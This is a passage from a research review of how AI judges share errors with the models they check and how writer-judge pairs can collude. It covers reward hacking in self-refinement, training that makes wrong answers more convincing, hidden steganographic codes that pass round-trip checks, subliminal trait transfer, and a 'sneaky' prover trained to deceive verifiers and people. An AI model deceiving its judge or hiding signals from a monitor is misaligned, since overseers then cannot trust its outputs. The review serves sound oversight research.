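For example, two models might both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model may have rejected the true claim and accepted the false one, which someone who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish from a correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without labels or further assumptions.

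On the reading, entailment and film-review datasets, 8% to 37% of the pairs in which two models' answers accepted the same claim were false agreements, after correction for the bias towards "Yes". The floor was 2% to 11%. Probes had fewer false agreements, but the floor accounted for a smaller share of them, because a probe trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradicts itself. A low floor can therefore mean that two judges share few errors or that they are consistently wrong.

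A similar check could work for user intent. A developer could ask two judges whether a command keeps the client's meeting and, separately, whether it cancels that meeting. If both judges answer "Yes" to both questions, they share an error. But someone has to know to ask about the client's meeting, and Gorbett and colleagues did not test requests of this kind.

They also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. On familiar datasets it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, but on new datasets only about 64%. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both. An ordinary logistic truth probe trained on the same dataset did better, at 90%. So a more accurate judge may find more of these errors than a method designed to find shared errors.

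### A judge from another family

Developers commonly choose a judge from a different family than the model being judged, as Doan and colleagues did for their rewritten messages. This avoids most of the bias that judges have towards models in their own family. It should also make shared errors less common, which Gorbett and colleagues tested.

Over all pairs, the average correlation between errors was higher within families than across them, at 0.36 and 0.26 with mass-mean probes and 0.42 and 0.35 with logistic probes. False agreement differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% and 8.9% with logistic probes.

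The comparison was slightly unfair to cross-family pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The next table leaves them out and splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

| Verdicts from | Pairs | Chance term | Correlation term | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
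| Mass-mean probes | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean probes | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic probes | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Even in this fairer comparison, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement by at most one percentage point. Among models of similar size, there was no clear reduction. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

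Switching to a judge from another model family can increase shared errors if the new judge is less accurate. Suppose the writer's error rate is 10%. If a judge from the same family has a 5% error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the writer's, both models err on about 2.9% of requests. With a judge from another family that has a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.26, both err on about 3.3%.

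The study is good evidence against treating a different model family as a safeguard in itself. But its models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. If models from the same family share more errors in that setting, switching families could help more than it did in this study.

### How many votes a panel has

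A developer can also ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough panel is almost always right. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tasks were entailment questions, each labeled by 100 people. These questions are fairly similar to checking whether an output preserves meaning.

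If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. As the panel grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

| Task | Independent votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
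|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tasks. A developer needs labelled examples to identify that member, and the best judge on MNLI, Qwen3-32B, was not the best on SNLI. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.46. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The exception was an unstable method that closed more of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than plain voting on AlphaNLI.

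Model family made little difference here too. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The judges in each of the three most similar pairs were from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60).

People disagreed on many of the test items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. By a rough estimate, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

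When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 37% when at least one dissented. If their errors were independent, they would almost never be unanimously wrong. The 9.1% is not the rate at which a gate would accept wrong outputs, because about half of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong came from calling a pair a contradiction when people did not. A gate that accepts only entailment would wrongly reject those outputs, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting a wrong one.

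Panels are more useful for correcting judges that are individually too strict or too lenient. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five models score their own and each other's answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's scores put its own answers in a tie for first place, but the full panel ranked them last. With five judge calls per question, relying on one randomly chosen judge gave a different top model than the full panel did 51% of the time. Rotating through all five judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls.

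The standard in that comparison was the panel's own average. If $b_j$ is how far judge $j$'s scores lie above the correct ones, the panel's average is off by $\bar b$, the mean of the $b_j$. One judge's leniency can cancel another's strictness, but if all the judges miss the same missing condition, averaging does not correct the error. Zhu and colleagues say this and recommend checking the panel against human or expert ratings.

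### A different kind of judge

The theory of N-version programming suggests using a judge that works by a different method. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried this with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose among a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, but write no explanation. They compared these models with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments about essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts that people had already rated.

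Decision models were often about as accurate as the LLM judges and far cheaper, but they made similar mistakes. On the questions with graded answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev made its most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often (94.8%).

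Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human ratings. Where several people had rated the text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The judges may also have lacked information. Jev and the LLM judges graded the learner essays lower than the human raters did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If so, the judges made the same errors because they all had the same incomplete instructions. A short request that leaves something unsaid could easily have the same effect.

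Because the two kinds of judge shared errors, combining them improved accuracy little. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. This saved money, but even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that began with Jev and fell back on the cheaper LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. A cascade improves accuracy only if the first judge is right on some cases that the second would get wrong, and there were few of those. Majority votes did not reliably improve accuracy.

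The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests. Its developers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same model family as one of the LLM judges, to label some of its training data, but they don't say how much. Jev's developers have not disclosed its training data, so the study can't show whether a different kind of model with unrelated training would make different mistakes.

### Answers written by experts

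An expert's correct answer gives the judge information it may not have learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. They added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models.

In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer to the question as a reference. Its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer itself and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Writing out an answer first therefore does not prevent a judge's misunderstanding of a question from affecting its judgment.

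Giving the judges an expert's answer removed most of this weakness. It helped every judge in both kinds of test, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could do better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one. A correct answer from a model also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an average agreement of 0.69 with an expert's answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.46 with no reference. With a deliberately wrong reference, agreement dropped to 0.21.

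Model-written references need verification because they are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answers GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Using those answers to grade other models would have passed GPT-4's mistakes on to the judge.

Users rarely have a full reference for a translation or summary, but they can list the details that must be preserved. A user who adds "the client's meeting stays, and 'biweekly' means every second week" settles two points on which the writing model and the judging model might otherwise make the same mistake. The list doesn't help with details the user didn't think to mention.

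## Writers and judges that are the same model or were trained together

A judge can pass a writer's error because of something the two models share. Some of these collusion-like failures need no contact between the models, as when both misread "biweekly" the same way. Others need a closer connection. The table orders them by how close a connection they require.

| Failure | What it requires | What a tester might see |
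|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Both models misread the same requests | The judge accepts the misreading even when a person wrote the output |
| Favoritism | The judge overrates text from its relatives | Unrelated judges score the same output lower |
| Feedback loop | The writer revises with the judge's comments in view | A copy of the judge that has not seen the conversation gives lower scores |
| Private code | Training rewards both models for the same result | Harmless rewording of the output changes the verdict |
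| Deliberate coordination | Both models aim to get errors past the check | More errors pass when the writer knows which model is judging |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, an unrelated judge may give lower scores simply because it is stricter. Shared error and favoritism have by far the most evidence. Evidence on the other three comes mostly from tasks other than preserving a user's intent.

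### Revising within one conversation

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. Three people then rated each version with the same scoring guide. No rater saw two versions of the same essay.

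When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds of revision, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the judge's view of the earlier conversation was an important cause of the inflated scores.

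Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human scores, and the gap was larger with three earlier rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, too few to rule out a small gap. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

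Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge misread the scoring guide in the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the separate copy was also the same model and had the same guide. The experiment never paired two different models, so it can't show how much the shared model mattered.

Later results also suggest that models are poor at revising their own work without outside help. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that keeping a revision only when the model's own feedback rates it higher amplifies self-bias. In *FinLFQA* (2025), every model tested got worse at financial questions when it revised its answers using only its own feedback. Feedback from Llama-3.3-70B improved the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from the same family, so a related judge can be useful if it is more capable than the writer.

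*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own answer and in text from outside. They often corrected only the outside text, a blind spot that measured 64.5% on average. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted more corrections, so the models had some of the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

One possible remedy is to run the review in a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, which is not clearly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation. A second review in the original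 conversation scored 21.7%. The 27.1% figure leaves out one of three runs because Song could not verify its records.

In Song's new conversations, the reviewer saw only the finished text, so it could not have checked that text against a request. Reviewers that also received the original prompt found 21.8% of the errors, but the errors were faults in the text rather than departures from the prompt. A judge of intent needs everything the user said, including much earlier instructions such as Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval. It doesn't need the writer's drafts or its own earlier scores.

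### Training on its own verdicts

A feedback loop can also change the model itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

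Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the models could reason and got 76–88% of answers right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so an accurate writer leaves little room for inflation.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had no part in the training. The false-acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91% for Qwen3-4B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the model had not developed a private code, which should not have affected unrelated judges. Requiring judges from all three families to agree did not solve the problem, because the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 44% to 55%.

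Telling the judge to recompute the answer before comparing left its false-acceptance rate at 72%. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before using the writer's reduced the rate to 1%. If the two answers are independent and the judge accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Therefore

$$1-q_0\le 1-a ,$$

where $1-q_0$ is the false-acceptance rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems the writer got wrong. In this experiment the limit was about 7%.

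Similarly, a judge of intent could write its own calendar command from the request before it reads the writer's. But two correct commands may look different, so comparing them requires another judgment about meaning. The method also fails if the judge misreads "biweekly" the same way as the writer, because the two wrong commands will match.

### A code hidden in maps

A private code did emerge in a pair of image networks. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a network $F$ to turn aerial photographs into maps and a network $G$ to turn maps into photographs. The training data contained no matched pairs. Instead, two more networks checked that the outputs looked like real maps and photographs, and a round-trip check penalized

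$$\|G(F(x))-x\|+\|F(G(y))-y\|$$

for a photograph $x$ and a map $y$. This resembles a back-translation check, except that both translators learn together.

One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the generated map the roof was solid gray, yet $G$ restored the dots perfectly. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found faint variation in parts of the map that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range, too faint to see, ruined the reconstruction, and so did compressing the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise had little effect. $G$ therefore relied mostly on fine detail, not on the shapes a person would see.

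The round-trip check practically forced the networks to do this. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show roof colors or individual trees. If $F$ gave two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly the same map $m$, then $G$ would return one photograph for both, and

$$\|G(m)-x_1\|+\|G(m)-x_2\|\ge\|x_1-x_2\| .$$

The only way to get below this limit is to make the two maps differ, and the networks checking for realism discourage visible differences.

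Passing the round trip is therefore weak evidence that the visible content is right. Suppose an output has a visible part $v$ and a hidden part $h$, and $h$ is enough to identify the original. Then $G$ can reconstruct the original from $h$ alone, even if $v$ is missing a street. Chu and colleagues showed that they could start from almost any map and, with invisible changes, make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. They did not report that the maps from ordinary training were wrong, and dots on a roof don't belong on a map anyway. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the effect "internal steganography", meaning that the network hides a message inside an innocent-looking image.

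As training went on, smaller changes to a map were enough to control $G$. Chu and colleagues describe $G$ as "cooperating", but this required no intention, because both networks were trained to reduce the same penalty and a hidden signal reduced it.

Text can also carry hidden information. Suppose a developer trains a writer and a back-translator together and rewards them for recovering the user's request. Given "cancel every meeting except the client's", the writer might produce "cancel every meeting" with a double space, and the back-translator might learn to turn the double space into "except the client's". The back-translator would recover the request, but the calendar program would still cancel the client's meeting. This example is hypothetical, and the image experiment doesn't show how easily language models would learn such a code.

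Mei and Douglas's check on Lean statements was less exposed to this because they did not train the translator together with the writer, and they removed comments before translating. A developer can also standardize spacing and formatting, or have another model reword the output before the back-translation. If rewording makes the reconstruction much worse, the output may contain a hidden signal, but the rewording might also have changed the meaning.

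### Traits passed through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything else. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers and never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

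The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student based on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student's rate rose from zero to a few percent.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer of preferences even between models with different architectures, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary. The study compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. When student and teacher had the same base model, 97% of students gave the animal their teacher preferred a higher probability than every control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students.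 When the architectures differed, 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

Skills can transfer as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters by learning from a teacher's answers to general instructions. Its accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, did not improve.

The effect is real but depends heavily on the set-up, and its cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student needs the same starting weights to trace patterns in the numbers back to the teacher's bias, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. In one family of small models, though, Tang and colleagues kept 40–92% of the effect using random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared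 when training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small model trained that way. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed.

### Traits passed through a judge's scores

A judge's scores can pass a trait to the writer, even though the judge normally gives it no text to imitate. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write number sequences. The judge was a copy of that model instructed to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers labeled as "preferred" the sequence whose probability under the judge rose most because of that instruction. They then trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels. The first student favored the animal more strongly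 than the second on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but on only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

The procedure was designed to extract the judge's bias and required access to the judge's internal probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues also had the judge choose between two sequences by answering in text, as an ordinary LLM judge would. The comparison then gave 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the preference did not pass to the student as intended. Judges that had learned the preference through training did better, but not for every animal.

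Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward closer to normal training. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and its reward was the probability that the judge assigned to them. The judge was the same base model as the student, but with a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi tested 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and found that the judge's preference transferred to the student in 17 of them, after correcting for the number of tests. The shifts were small. The student's odds of naming one animal over the other differed by about 2% to 18% between runs whose judges preferred opposite animals in the pair, and its sampled answers rarely changed.

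Kim and Choi found no reliable transfer of the judge's preference to the student in any single combination when the judge came from another family or was a larger model from the student's own family. They also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The preferences for rudeness and harshness appeared in the Qwen student's answers about itself, shifting its implied choices by up to one percentage point. In two other cases, the student's preference had moved away from the judge's by the end of training.

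These experiments suggest that when a judge supplies a training reward, the writer may pick up some of the judge's preferences, so two models that started from the same base could become even more alike. Neither study tested whether the writer also picks up the judge's misreadings of requests, or whether the judge then accepts more wrong outputs. If the judge only accepts or rejects finished outputs and neither model trains on the results, traits cannot pass between them this way.

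### No evidence of deliberate coordination

None of these experiments found a writer and a judge deliberately working together to get errors past a check. Pan and colleagues did not tell either role that the other was a language model. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also misled unrelated judges, so they did not depend on coordination between two copies of a model. Kim and Choi attribute the transfer they found to "accidental compatibility" between a judge's preferences and the way a student learns.

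Magistrali and colleagues came closest to testing deliberate steering. They instructed a text-based judge to choose the response that best matched its "inner preferences", and it still failed to pass on the preference reliably. But the experiments are weak evidence that models would not coordinate if they had a reason to, because none measured how many errors the judge let through when it and the writer had a common goal and had each been told about the other.

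### Training the judge against the writer

The CycleGAN networks shared a reward, so a hidden signal increased the reward for both. A developer can instead give the two models opposing rewards. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a writer, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the judge, or verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role.

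The verifier learned from solutions with known answers. In simplified form, its reward was

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\ell(v(h),c(h))\right]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\ell(v(s),c(s))\right],$$

where $h$ is a helpful solution and $s$ a sneaky one, $v$ is the verifier's score, $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ measures the error in the score. Accepting a wrong solution lowers this reward, so a trick that works in one round becomes training data for the next.

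Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

The verifier improved even though it and the prover both came from the GPT-4 family. It got information from the known answers that neither model had to supply. For a judge of intent, that information would have to come from people, who would label outputs as faithful or unfaithful, including outputs that a writer produced to mislead the judge.

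*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) replaced these labels with examples of good answers. The judge learns to distinguish the examples from the writer's current answers, and the writer's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being an example. On multiplying four-digit numbers, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly. On a programming puzzle, it worked better after 4,000 training steps with a 32-billion-parameter judge. More capable judges generally gave better results. All the models were from the Qwen3 family.

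A judge trained this way may be a good teacher but a poor gate. If examples and the writer's answers are equally common in its training, the best possible judge gives an answer $y$ to a request $x$ the score

$$D(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{writer}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities of that answer among the examples and from the writer. Once the writer matches the examples perfectly, every answer it produces scores one half. The score also depends on the current writer, so a developer can't set a threshold once and keep it.

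The method rewards answers that resemble good ones, but these may not do what the user wanted. Bou and colleagues trained a writer to produce abstracts for US health research grants from their titles alone, and scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading models. A convincing abstract can still describe a project the applicant never planned. To use the method for calendar requests, the examples would have to be commands that users had confirmed. If few of those requests contained an exception like "except the client's", the judge would get little training in detecting when a command omitted one.
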